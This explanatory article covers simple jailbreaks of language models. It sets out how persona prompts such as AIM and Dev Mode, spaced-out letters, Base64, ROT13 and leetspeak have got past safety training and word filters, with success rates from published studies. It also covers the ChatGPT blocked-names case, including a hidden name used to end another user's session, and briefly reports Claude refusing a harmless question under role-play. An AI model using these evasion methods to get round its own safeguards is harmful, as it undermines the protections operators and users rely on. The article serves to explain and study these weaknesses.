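# Simple jailbreaks of language models: spaced-out words and personas without moral constraints

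## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it meets

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a language model to answer a request that its developer wanted it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce more text, a small piece at a time. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and the companies that run them often add filters that check what users send and what the model sends back. Safeguards include both this training and these filters. Users were sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

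Two of the simplest kinds of jailbreak take no technical skill. In one, the user puts spaces between the letters of a word, so that a filter looking for "pineapple" misses "p i n e a p p l e". In the other, the user tells the model to answer as a character with no moral constraints, which is intended to overcome the model's trained tendency to refuse.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and permitted requests

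*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defined a jailbreak in a way that later work has largely kept. An attacker takes a request P that the model was trained to refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attempt succeeds if the model's reply is an on-topic answer to P. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models hold up against jailbreaks, writes this as P′ = T(P), where T is any rewriting of the request. A human or machine judge compares the reply with P rather than P′, because rewriting can change the form of a request so much that nobody could match a reply against it. For example, suppose a chatbot may not discuss pineapples and a user asks, in spaced-out letters, for a pineapple cake recipe. The attempt succeeds if the chatbot gives a pineapple cake recipe.

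A request that was always allowed falls outside this definition, since there is no refusal to get around. If a model answers the plain request, rewording it has achieved nothing, but an experiment that doesn't test the plain version will wrongly count the answer as a successful jailbreak. Models also don't refuse consistently, so a jailbreak has to succeed more often than the plain request does. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to several models and counted a request as answered if any one of several tries worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 7% of them with five tries and 11% with 80.

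People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In the best-known form of prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read on another person's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling the assistant to recommend pineapple juice. The user has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim. In a jailbreak, the adversary is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes.

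Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw the clearest line between jailbreaks and prompt injection in *SoK*, a separate survey whose title opens with the same abbreviation (for "systematisation of knowledge"). They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get content that the model was trained to refuse. They define prompt injection by its method, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Some attacks are both, but each can occur without the other. For example, someone who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. Someone who sends a persona prompt to a model with no application around it has attempted a jailbreak without overriding anyone's instructions.

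Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats it as one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post of January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison called the same grouping a misclassification when it appeared in a report by the US standards agency. The later edition of that report, NIST (2025), places jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", which come from the system's main user, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by a third party. The distinction matters in practice because a defence that helps a model tell a user's instructions from the contents of a web page does little against a jailbreak, in which the request comes from the user.

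### One message, four stages

Suppose a user asks a recipe chatbot for a pineapple recipe, but the operator has banned the word "pineapple". *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the route of such a message as Filter(Model(Filter(P))). The notation reads from the inside out: a first filter checks the prompt P, the model answers whatever gets through, and a second filter checks the answer. A tokenizer, which turns text into units the model can process, sits between the first filter and the model. Not every service has both filters, but the order is the same where they exist.

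**The input filter** checks a message before the language model processes it. The simplest kind is a banned-word list, which blocks any text containing a listed string. More elaborate filters work in steps. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a filter in which each step can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it. The first step checks the prompt against hand-written character patterns, which takes less than a millisecond. Prompts that this step doesn't settle go to a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and those that the classifier can't settle with confidence go to a larger model that needs a graphics processor. The small classifier and the larger model are both classifier guards, which are separate trained models that label text as allowed or not.

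Filtering early is appealing mostly because it adds almost no delay and leaves the main model unchanged. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists two drawbacks. Filters have a high rate of false positives, meaning they block harmless text, and they don't take meaning into account. These drawbacks apply more to pattern matching than to classifier guards, which respond to meaning to some degree.

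**The tokenizer** cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. Each tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Damianakis and Psounis take 100,000 as a typical size. One tokenizer might keep "pineapple" whole while another cuts it into "pine" and "apple". Each token has a number, and the model receives these numbers instead of letters. A word list compares the characters in a message, while the model computes with token numbers. A classifier guard built on a language model has its own tokenizer, which may cut the text differently.

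Nobody can write down every wording of a forbidden request in advance. A sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^250 forms. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the readable ones are still far too many to list.

Before a model starts to answer, the software joins the user's message to other text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout. A system prompt, which users normally cannot see, comes first and sets out how the model should behave. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in turn, separated by special marker tokens. The user controls only their own messages. Vendors rank these parts. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the text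 of a retrieved web page has no authority. The model learns this ranking in training, but it receives all the parts as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel to enforce the ranking.

Whether the model then refuses depends on how its developer trained it. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. It gets nearly all of its knowledge from this text, including the unwanted parts. Next, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The preferences typically cover helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks, and harmlessness, which means declining when the result could hurt someone. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse.

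Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal much more likely than the opening words of an answer after a harmful request. Refusals don't come from a list of forbidden topics, and the model still has the knowledge it gained in pre-training. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it further on ten examples through OpenAI's own customisation service, for under 20 cents. This is a heavier intervention than a jailbreak prompt because it changes the model itself, but it shows how little it took to undo the safety training of a 2023 model.

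**The output filter** receives the finished answer, sometimes together with the prompt. It may be another word list, another classifier guard, or a general-purpose language model given a written policy. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in that last role. An output filter has a clear advantage against disguised spelling. If a user spaces out the letters of "pineapple" in the question but doesn't ask for a disguised reply, the model will probably write the word normally in its answer, where even a crude word list can catch it.

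Most early studies of jailbreaks tested the model alone. Xin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the input filter, the answer passed the output filter, and the answer was harmful. They ran ten published attack methods on 417 harmful requests and used 417 harmless requests on the same topics to check for false positives. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one of their filters, but a real service runs its own filter, not the best of several, so it may miss attacks that another filter would catch. On one set of prompts that presented the request as a programming exercise, one filter flagged 5% at the input stage and another flagged all of them.

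### Two causes of failure

The most influential explanation of why safety training fails dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, which NIST's taxonomy now uses to classify hand-written jailbreaks. *From Models to Services* still cited them in November 2026.

Wei and colleagues called the first cause competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions, and refusing harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak of this type creates a case where the model cannot satisfy them all, because refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing implausible text. Wei and colleagues tested this with a prompt that told the model to begin its reply with a set cheerful phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it. After the cheerful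 opening, a refusal would be an odd continuation, which pre-training has made unlikely.

To test whether the wording mattered, they replaced the phrase with a plain "Hello!", which a refusal can naturally follow. GPT-4's rate of restricted answers fell from 22% to 6%. A second prompt banned common refusal language, such as apologies and the word "cannot", and drew restricted answers 25% of the time. When they inverted the rules, so that the prompt invited apologies, the rate was zero. These paired tests are the paper's best evidence for competing objectives, because each pair keeps the same request and the same kind of instruction and changes the feature central to the theory. The first pair is less well controlled, since "Hello!" is also far shorter than the phrase it replaced.

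Persona prompts belong mainly in this category. A model that is good at following instructions is also good at staying in character, and a detailed description of a character who never refuses makes that skill work against the safety training. NIST also puts role-play in this category.

The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to read and write in forms in which it was not trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters and digits, in which "pineapple" becomes "cGluZWFwcGxl". GPT-4 learned to read Base64 in pre-training, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 gave restricted content in response to 34% of requests,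 compared with 3% for the same requests in plain English.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave restricted answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, no more than for plain ones. It was protected by its inability to read Base64, which left 91% of its replies neither a refusal nor an answer. The stronger model had learned to read Base64 without becoming correspondingly more cautious, so in this case more capability brought a new weakness. Spaced-out letters, reversed words and symbols in place of letters may exploit the same kind of gap, and NIST classes such character-level changes as mismatched generalisation.

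Wei and colleagues called the two causes hypotheses and acknowledged that they could confirm them only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. Two years later, Peláez-González and colleagues still considered the reasons for particular failures poorly understood. They added a third cause, lack of robustness: safety training may include too few examples of a type of harmful request, so that a small change to the wording can stop the model refusing. This seems hard to distinguish from mismatched generalisation when the change is as small as a single misspelt word. An attack can also easily exploit both of the original causes, as the strongest attacks of 2023 did.

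### Personas against disguises in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) trying to provoke its models. The developers had therefore already marked these requests as ones to refuse. The researchers used a second set of 317 requests to check whether the attacks just happened to suit the first set. GPT-4 generated these requests, and the researchers discarded any that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked plainly. They did not look at the second set until they had finished collecting data, and they tested only the three strongest attacks on it.

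The researchers read every reply themselves and labelled it as a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear. The unclear label covered replies in which the model misunderstood the request or strayed from it. The answers often seemed informative and accurate to the researchers, but they did not score accuracy or usefulness, so wrong instructions counted the same as correct ones. The figures therefore show how often the models gave harmful answers instead of refusing, but not how much those answers would have helped an attacker.

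Four of the 30 methods were persona prompts that the researchers took from a public website where users shared and ranked jailbreaks. Three others changed individual characters in the request. One removed the vowels, so "pineapple" became "pnppl". Another used ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet ("cvarnccyr"). The third used leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking symbols ("p!n3@ppl3"). GPT-4 replied to the 32 requests as follows.

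| What the user sent | Restricted answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Persona "AIM" | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Persona "Dev Mode v2" | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Persona "Dev Mode with Rant" | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Persona "Evil Confidant" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 84% | 6% |

With 32 requests, each one is worth about three percentage points. The two-request difference between leetspeak and missing vowels means very little, but chance can't plausibly explain the nineteen-request difference between missing vowels and AIM. AIM did even better on the larger set, at 86%.

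Personas clearly worked better than character-level disguises on this model, but the comparison was uneven. The persona prompts were the favourites of a site where many users had competed to find what worked, and they combined the character with other devices, including a set phrase to open each restricted answer, while the disguises were used alone. When the researchers combined Base64 with a forced opening and a ban on refusal words, GPT-4's rate rose to 56%, in the same range as the personas, and with further additions it reached 94%.

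The refusal column explains much of the disguises' weakness. GPT-4 refused more than 80% of requests in leetspeak or without vowels, so it could read them and its safety training mostly carried over. ROT13 failed because the model usually could not decode it well enough to give a relevant reply. To get past a model, a disguise has to be readable but strange enough that the safety training does not carry over. Wei and colleagues did not test spaced-out letters or a word-list filter, the safeguard that spacing is best suited to defeat. Their low figures for disguises reflect a model's own refusals and don't show how such text fares against a filter.

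Evil Confidant, an unusual case among the personas, never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message. When the researchers put the same instructions in the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot edit, GPT-4 gave restricted answers 53% of the time. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the persona worked 66% of the time even as a user's message. A persona's effect evidently depended on where its text was placed and which model was used, as well as on its content.

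Three of the four personas never worked on Claude v1.3. The fourth, Dev Mode with Rant, succeeded on 9% of requests, although the paper's text gives zero for all role-play. The researchers saw signs that Anthropic had trained the model specifically against harmful role-play. That training also made Claude refuse to answer a harmless question about a unicorn under two of the personas. Other attacks still worked, and for each of the 32 requests at least one of the tested methods succeeded.

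These figures are from the spring of 2023, and the famous personas now work poorly. When Luo and Han tried AIM, a Dev Mode prompt and the similar DAN ("Do Anything Now") on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the success rates were 0% or 1%, lower than for the plain request.

### The case for equally capable safeguards

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either cause. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises. Their example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. Its training rewarded the answers people preferred, but penalised the model for drifting away from its pre-trained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Refusing was one of several aims, and a larger model trained this way would still have to trade them off. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with size, because each new skill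 lets the model understand another form of text, which safety training may not have covered. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but they expected that a successor might.

From this, Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity, the requirement that the mechanisms protecting a model be as sophisticated as the model itself. For example, if a model can read and write Base64 but its filter cannot decode it, the filter can miss both a harmful request in Base64 and the model's encoded answer. Any skill that the model has and the filter lacks could be exploited in this way. Human reviewers may also struggle with encoded text unless they have tools to help. Wei and colleagues concluded that future models would probably need models of similar ability to protect them.

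The parity argument is strongest when the attacker knows, or can discover, what the filter cannot read. Weaker filters can still be useful. A filter that cannot decode Base64 could block anything that looks like Base64, although it would also refuse some programmers with legitimate reasons for using it. Luo and Han found that two small guards, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) between them, cut the success of five strong attacks by roughly 85 to 90% on two models released in 2026, while wrongly blocking about 1% of harmless prompts. However, they had picked those attacks for their success against models with no guard, so nobody had tuned the prompts to get past these two guards, as an attacker would in the situation the parity argument addresses.

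A guard as capable as the model it protects may still miss some jailbreaks. NIST warns that detection systems built on language models can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. A guard trained on similar data, with similar gaps in its safety training, could decode a disguised request and still let it through. A guard as large as the model it protects could also roughly double the computing needed for each message, so operators still start with filters that need little computing.

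## What a banned-word list matches, misses and wrongly blocks

A banned-word list takes the least computation of these filters. It works on strings, which are sequences of characters. To look for "apple" in "pineapple", a program can compare the five letters of "apple" with the first five letters of "pineapple" ("pinea"), then with the five that start at the second letter ("ineap"), and so on until all five letters match. A string of m characters can start at n − m + 1 places in a text of n characters. Here that is 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 places, and the last one matches.

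Nothing in this procedure depends on what the word means, who wrote it or what the rest of the message is about.

### Substrings, whole words and capital letters

The operator has to decide what counts as an occurrence of a banned string. Substring matching finds the string anywhere, even inside a longer word, while whole-word matching finds it only as a separate word. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, the reference documentation for a chatbot-building service, illustrates the two settings with the dummy word "foo". Substring matching finds it in "afoobar", while whole-word matching finds it in "a foo bar" but not in "foobar". Substring matching is the default.

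Differences in capitalisation can also prevent a match, because a computer stores "A" and "a" as different characters. Many filters therefore ignore case, usually by converting both the text and the list to lower case before comparing them. This is a simple kind of normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form before checking it. A small drawback is that an operator who bans the company name "Apple" also blocks mentions of the fruit.

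The table shows how three versions of a filter treat the single entry "apple".

| Text | Substring, case matters | Substring, case ignored | Whole word, case ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple pie | match | match | match |
| Apple pie | no match | match | match |
| baked apples | match | match | no match |
| pineapple cake | match | match | no match |
| a p p l e pie | no match | no match | no match |
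| the fruit in a tarte Tatin | no match | no match | no match |

No version blocks all talk of apples and nothing else. Substring matching blocks the pineapple cake, while whole-word matching misses the plural. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes on Amazon's AI services, the word filter in Amazon Bedrock also matches whole words, so "competitor" misses "competitors". In *Denied words*, a help page for another chatbot-building product, the example "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography" or "encrypt". That suits an operator who wants to block talk of cryptocurrency but not cryptography.

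One remedy is to list every form of a word separately. Another is to use a regular expression, a pattern that matches many strings and could cover "apple" and "apples" while leaving out "pineapple". Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes blocklists in which operators can enter either exact strings or regular expressions. Neither remedy helps much with the last row of the table, where the writer describes the fruit without naming it.

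### The Scunthorpe problem and the two kinds of error

Besides producing false positives, a word list can make the opposite error and miss a message that breaks the operator's rules.

The best-known false positive involves Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains a swear word. Tedium (2016) recounts that when the American internet provider AOL entered the UK market in 1996, its system refused the town's name and residents could not sign up. While AOL worked on a fix, it spelled the name with an "o" in place of the "u". Anyone who wanted to swear could get past the filter the same way, by changing one letter. People now use "the Scunthorpe problem" for any case in which a filter blocks innocent text because of the letters inside it.

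Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it would also have missed swear words that users had run together with other words. Lengthening a list involves the same trade-off. Adding an entry can't unblock anything, so it can't increase the number of missed violations or reduce the number of false positives. It adds false positives if it matches harmless text that the list previously allowed.

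Even an entry that seems well chosen can block many harmless messages, because most messages are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and 100 of them break its rules. A new entry appears in half of those 100 and in one in every thousand of the rest. It will block 50 violations and about 1,000 harmless messages, so roughly 95% of the messages it blocks will be harmless.

Operators can also keep a list of exceptions, such as "Scunthorpe", that the filter lets through. This works for known cases, but operators usually add an exception only after the filter has wrongly blocked someone.

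### Words as a stand-in for meaning

Matching only whole words does not prevent every false positive, because a banned word can also have an innocent meaning. In 2006, a man in Manchester discovered that his council's email filter had blocked his objections to a planning application because he had used the word "erection" for a building.

Chatbots constantly face this problem because people ask them about all kinds of subjects. A chemistry teacher might ask why lead poisons, or disables, the catalyst in a car's exhaust, and a substring filter with "poison" on its list would block the question. But someone who wants to make a neighbour's dog ill can ask for help without using "poison" or any other obvious word. The operator could add "ill" to the list, but then the filter would block most conversations about health, along with every message containing "will" or "still".

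Microsoft's instructions for Azure AI Content Safety, a service that checks text for other applications, use an example blocklist with the entries "bleed" and "blood". The list catches the sample message, a violent threat that includes the word "bleed". It would also catch a question about gums that bleed, and would miss the threat if the writer had mentioned bruises instead. In Microsoft's example, classifiers also rate the text for violence, hatred and other categories, and unlike the list, they might distinguish the threat from the dental question.

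No list can hold every wording of a forbidden request. This matters less for swear words and brand names, where the listed strings closely match what the operator wants to stop, than for requests for dangerous help, where they match it poorly.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that a handful of names could end their conversations. A personal name might seem a good candidate for a word list because it is a fixed string that refers to a particular person.

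"David Mayer" was the first name to attract attention. Reddit users were discussing it by 26 November, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). When users asked who David Mayer was, the chatbot began an answer and then stopped. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the text already on the screen disappeared and was replaced by the error message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users then had to open a new conversation to continue, as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024).

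Users soon found five more names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for a reason behind each of the six. The table combines its findings with other reporting.

| Blocked name | Probable person | Known history with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false statement about bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim |
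| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection lawyer | Wrote in 2023 about using EU law to have personal data deleted from ChatGPT |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | No known complaint |
| David Faber | Perhaps the American television news anchor | No known complaint |
| David Mayer | Unclear | No known complaint |

Hood's case was probably the first. ChatGPT had named Hood among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving a company owned by Australia's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who reported the bribes, and he was never charged (Fortune, 2023). According to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters first noticed in mid-2023 that the name broke ChatGPT, so a block of this kind had existed for well over a year before it became news.

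OpenAI spokesman Metin Parlak told The New York Times that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, but he declined to discuss individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). The company said of "David Mayer" that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and it removed that block in early December. The other five names still produced errors when the business magazine Entrepreneur tried them after the fix.

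The reasons for the list are therefore still partly guesswork. Complaints about false or personal information would explain why Hood, Turley and Scorza were on it, but not Zittrain, who said that he had not asked for a block. A complaint was evidently not enough to put someone on the list, since ChatGPT wrote the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, when Ars Technica tried it. Techdirt criticised Ars Technica for claiming in its headline to know the reason.

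The evidence about how the block worked is much better. Ars Technica reported that the same names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, or in the Playground, its test site for developers. Willison noted the same limit in the blog post *3rd December 2024*. If the models had been trained to avoid these names, they should have avoided them in the API too. A system prompt used only in ChatGPT could perhaps have explained that difference, but not the disappearing text. A model can't delete words it has already sent to the screen, so some other part of the system must have removed them.

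Users' attempts to disguise the name also suggest that the filter checked ChatGPT's answer for the name in its normal spelling. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT still broke when the user wrote the name backwards and asked the chatbot to reverse it. But in the thread *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that ChatGPT understood the name in Base64. Both results fit this explanation, because reversing the name forces the model to write it out, whereas understanding an encoded name does not. 404 Media also observed that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. A second filter may have checked the prompt, or ChatGPT may simply tend to repeat a name when someone asks about it.

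The filter also seems to have matched a string rather than a person. Many people online thought the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but The Wall Street Journal found that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally.

ChatGPT's explanations are poor evidence because a model normally has no access to the rules of a separate filter and can only produce a plausible guess. In one reply quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the chatbot wrote that safeguards for sensitive names caused the problem. According to Cuthbertson, it answered that it had no restrictions on particular names except in privacy or copyright cases.

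As a protection against defamation, the block was both too broad and too narrow. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, but also from truthfully saying that he had exposed the wrongdoing. It could not stop the model from making the same false claim about "the mayor in the banknote bribery case". It also affected anyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer.

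### Ending another person's session

If a blocked name ends the conversation, someone can use it to disrupt another person's session. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer (someone who specialises in writing instructions for language models) at Scale AI, demonstrated this with a picture of a mathematical equation. He had added the name "David Mayer" to the picture in barely visible text. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the session stopped, and the user would have had no obvious way to tell why. Ars Technica, which described the demonstration, pointed out that a website owner could similarly put a blocked name on a page to prevent ChatGPT from processing it.

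This is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, but simpler than most injections. The attacker only has to get a known string into the conversation and, if the filter checks only answers, into the reply. The model doesn't have to obey any instructions from the attacker. The damage is limited to an interrupted session, but that could matter to somebody relying on the assistant to work through a long document.

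Much of the harm came from how ChatGPT responded to a match, and a milder response would have reduced it. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* documents a filter that companies can place between their software and various language models. The filter can replace each listed word with a marker such as "[FILTERED]" and let the rest through. If ChatGPT had done this, the hidden name in Goodside's picture would have led to two missing words instead of ending the conversation.

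### Why operators still use lists

Techdirt argued that the name block may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but cannot be sustained as more people complain. That seems right for a service that can discuss anyone, but it is a weaker objection to banned-word lists in general, which suit some jobs well.

The most obvious advantage of a banned-word list is that it takes little computation, since standard search methods can look for thousands of strings in a single pass through a text. Lists are also quick to change. According to Microsoft's documentation, an edited entry usually takes effect within five minutes. Changing what a classifier blocks, by contrast, may mean collecting examples and training it again.

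A list is also predictable because the same text always gets the same result, which isn't true of a language model's refusals. When a list blocks something, the operator can find out why. Microsoft's service returns the entry that matched, and *Denied words* explains how to download the whole list as a spreadsheet, which a lawyer or manager could read without knowing anything about machine learning. Nobody can read a classifier guard that way. But this helps only people who have the list. ChatGPT's users had to work out OpenAI's blocked names by trial and error.

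AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all document word filters for AI applications. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the filter in Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses use language models. Operators can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each and turn on a list of profanities that Amazon keeps up to date. They can apply the filter to prompts, answers or both. They can also have it report matches without blocking them, which would let them count the false positives from a new entry before enforcing it. Microsoft limits each customer to 10,000 terms across all lists. Its service can stop as soon as a term matches, without running the classifiers. In Google Cloud's *Dialogflow v3 API*, the results of a banned-phrase check show whether the match was in the user's question or in the response.

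None of these companies presents a list as a complete safeguard. Microsoft says its classifiers are enough for most content moderation and offers lists for terms specific to a customer's business. AWS suggests using lists to block profanity and competitors' names, and provides separate tools for unwanted topics and for prompts meant to get around the rules. An operator can block a topic such as legal advice by describing it in ordinary language, without having to predict the words people will use to ask about it.

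Because a banned-word list is predictable, a user trying to get past it can change a blocked message one word at a time until it goes through, and so learn which string caused the block. Any change that works once will keep working until the operator edits the list.

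## Why a model can read spaced-out letters that a word list misses

One such change is to put spaces between the letters of the banned word. Suppose "pineapple" is on the list and a user writes "p i n e a p p l e". The filter finds no match, but the language model behind it can usually still work out the word.

### Seventeen characters and nine tokens

The spaced-out word has nine letters with eight spaces between them. A search for "pineapple" finds no match because any nine consecutive characters include at least four spaces. Whole-word matching also fails because it treats the message as nine one-letter words.

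The operator could add "p i n e a p p l e" to the list, but that would catch only this exact spacing. Each of the eight gaps between letters can either hold a space or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to write the word. The list would need an entry for each one, unless the filter removes spaces before checking.

Most current models split text into tokens using a method called byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. To build a vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into single bytes (for English, single characters) and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often into a new token. The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to each new message. Merges never join one word to the next across a space, so the letters of "p i n e a p p l e" stay apart. The model receives all nine letters in the right order, as about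 nine short tokens, most of them a letter together with the space before it.

The trick generally needs a checker that cannot read the text and a model that can. If the checker can read it, it blocks the message. If the model can't read it, the message gets through but the reply is useless, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo received requests in Base64. The same applies to other disguises, including ciphers and languages the checker does not cover.

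### How a model recovers the word

Models learn mostly from text with normal spacing, so it is not obvious that they would understand a word from its separate letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token.

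A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes new activations, the internal numbers that represent each token in its context. At every layer, the researchers found the five vocabulary tokens that each character's activations most resembled. They calculated a recovery score, R = |T ∩ P| / |T|, where T is the set of tokens in the normally written question and P is the set of tokens found anywhere in that layer. If a question had ten different tokens and seven of them turned up, R would be 0.7.

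At the best layer, average scores ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Whole words reappeared inside models that had received only characters. To test whether the models relied on these words, the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that corresponded to each recovered word. Accuracy fell substantially when the subtraction started in early layers, but changed little when it started in late ones. Starting early also meant altering more layers, which may account for some of the difference.

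A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Models use attention to combine information from different tokens. When the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words. With "p i n e a p p l e", the early layers probably combine the letters into something close to the model's usual representation of "pineapple". Later layers can then use it as if the user had written the word normally.

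Character-by-character input reduced accuracy less in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family. On a set of easy science questions, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 lost about 34 percentage points, while the 9-billion version lost only 3.5. Size is not the only factor, because among 7-billion-parameter models, an early one from the French company Mistral lost 58 points and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost 2.

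These experiments changed how the software split the text into tokens, but not the text itself. A chatbot user normally can't control the splitting and can only type spaces. This also makes it harder to tell where words end, because in a fully spaced message the gap between two words looks the same as the gap between two letters.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, tested real spaces, inserting them into 0% to 100% of the gaps between letters in steps of 10%. In their main task, a model received a document and a copy with some lines missing, and had to list those lines. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all released in 2025, did worst at intermediate levels of spacing and partly recovered when every gap had a space.

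The researchers think this happens because models can read whole words or single letters but have trouble with a mixture. Partial spacing produces irregular pieces, such as "pi neap ple", that suit neither way of reading. If that is right, more regular breaks should do less harm. When the researchers put at most one space in each word, always after the first letter, the dip in the middle shrank considerably for contracts and maths texts. Giving Gemini three solved examples of the task did not remove the dip, which suggests that the model had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

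Finding missing lines requires comparing two long texts exactly, which is much more than a model needs to do to understand a request. On single maths problems, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores at every level of spacing, although Gemini dipped again in the middle. A request for a pineapple recipe is more like the maths problem, and if only one word is spaced out, the rest of the sentence also helps the model work out what it says.

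### Typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Spacing out a word damages it only mildly, because the letters stay in the same order. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested more severe damage. They altered problems from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and counted how often models still gave the right answer. This is a reasonable test of reading because a model that misses a quantity will usually get the answer wrong.

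The researchers damaged the text in three ways. For typos, they made four changes to each selected word: they deleted a letter, replaced another with a similar one, swapped two neighbours and inserted a random letter. "Pineapple" might become "piseppkle". For shuffling, they put all the letters of a word in random order, as in "eplnpipae". For the third, they added one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. A computer stores these characters but does not display them, so the problem looked normal on screen while its tokens broke up into single letters with noise between them.

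The table shows the percentage of problems that each of six of the models solved. DeepSeek-Reasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. The two larger Qwen3 models can do the same in an optional "thinking" mode, but their scores here are without it.

| Model | Undamaged text | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
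|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
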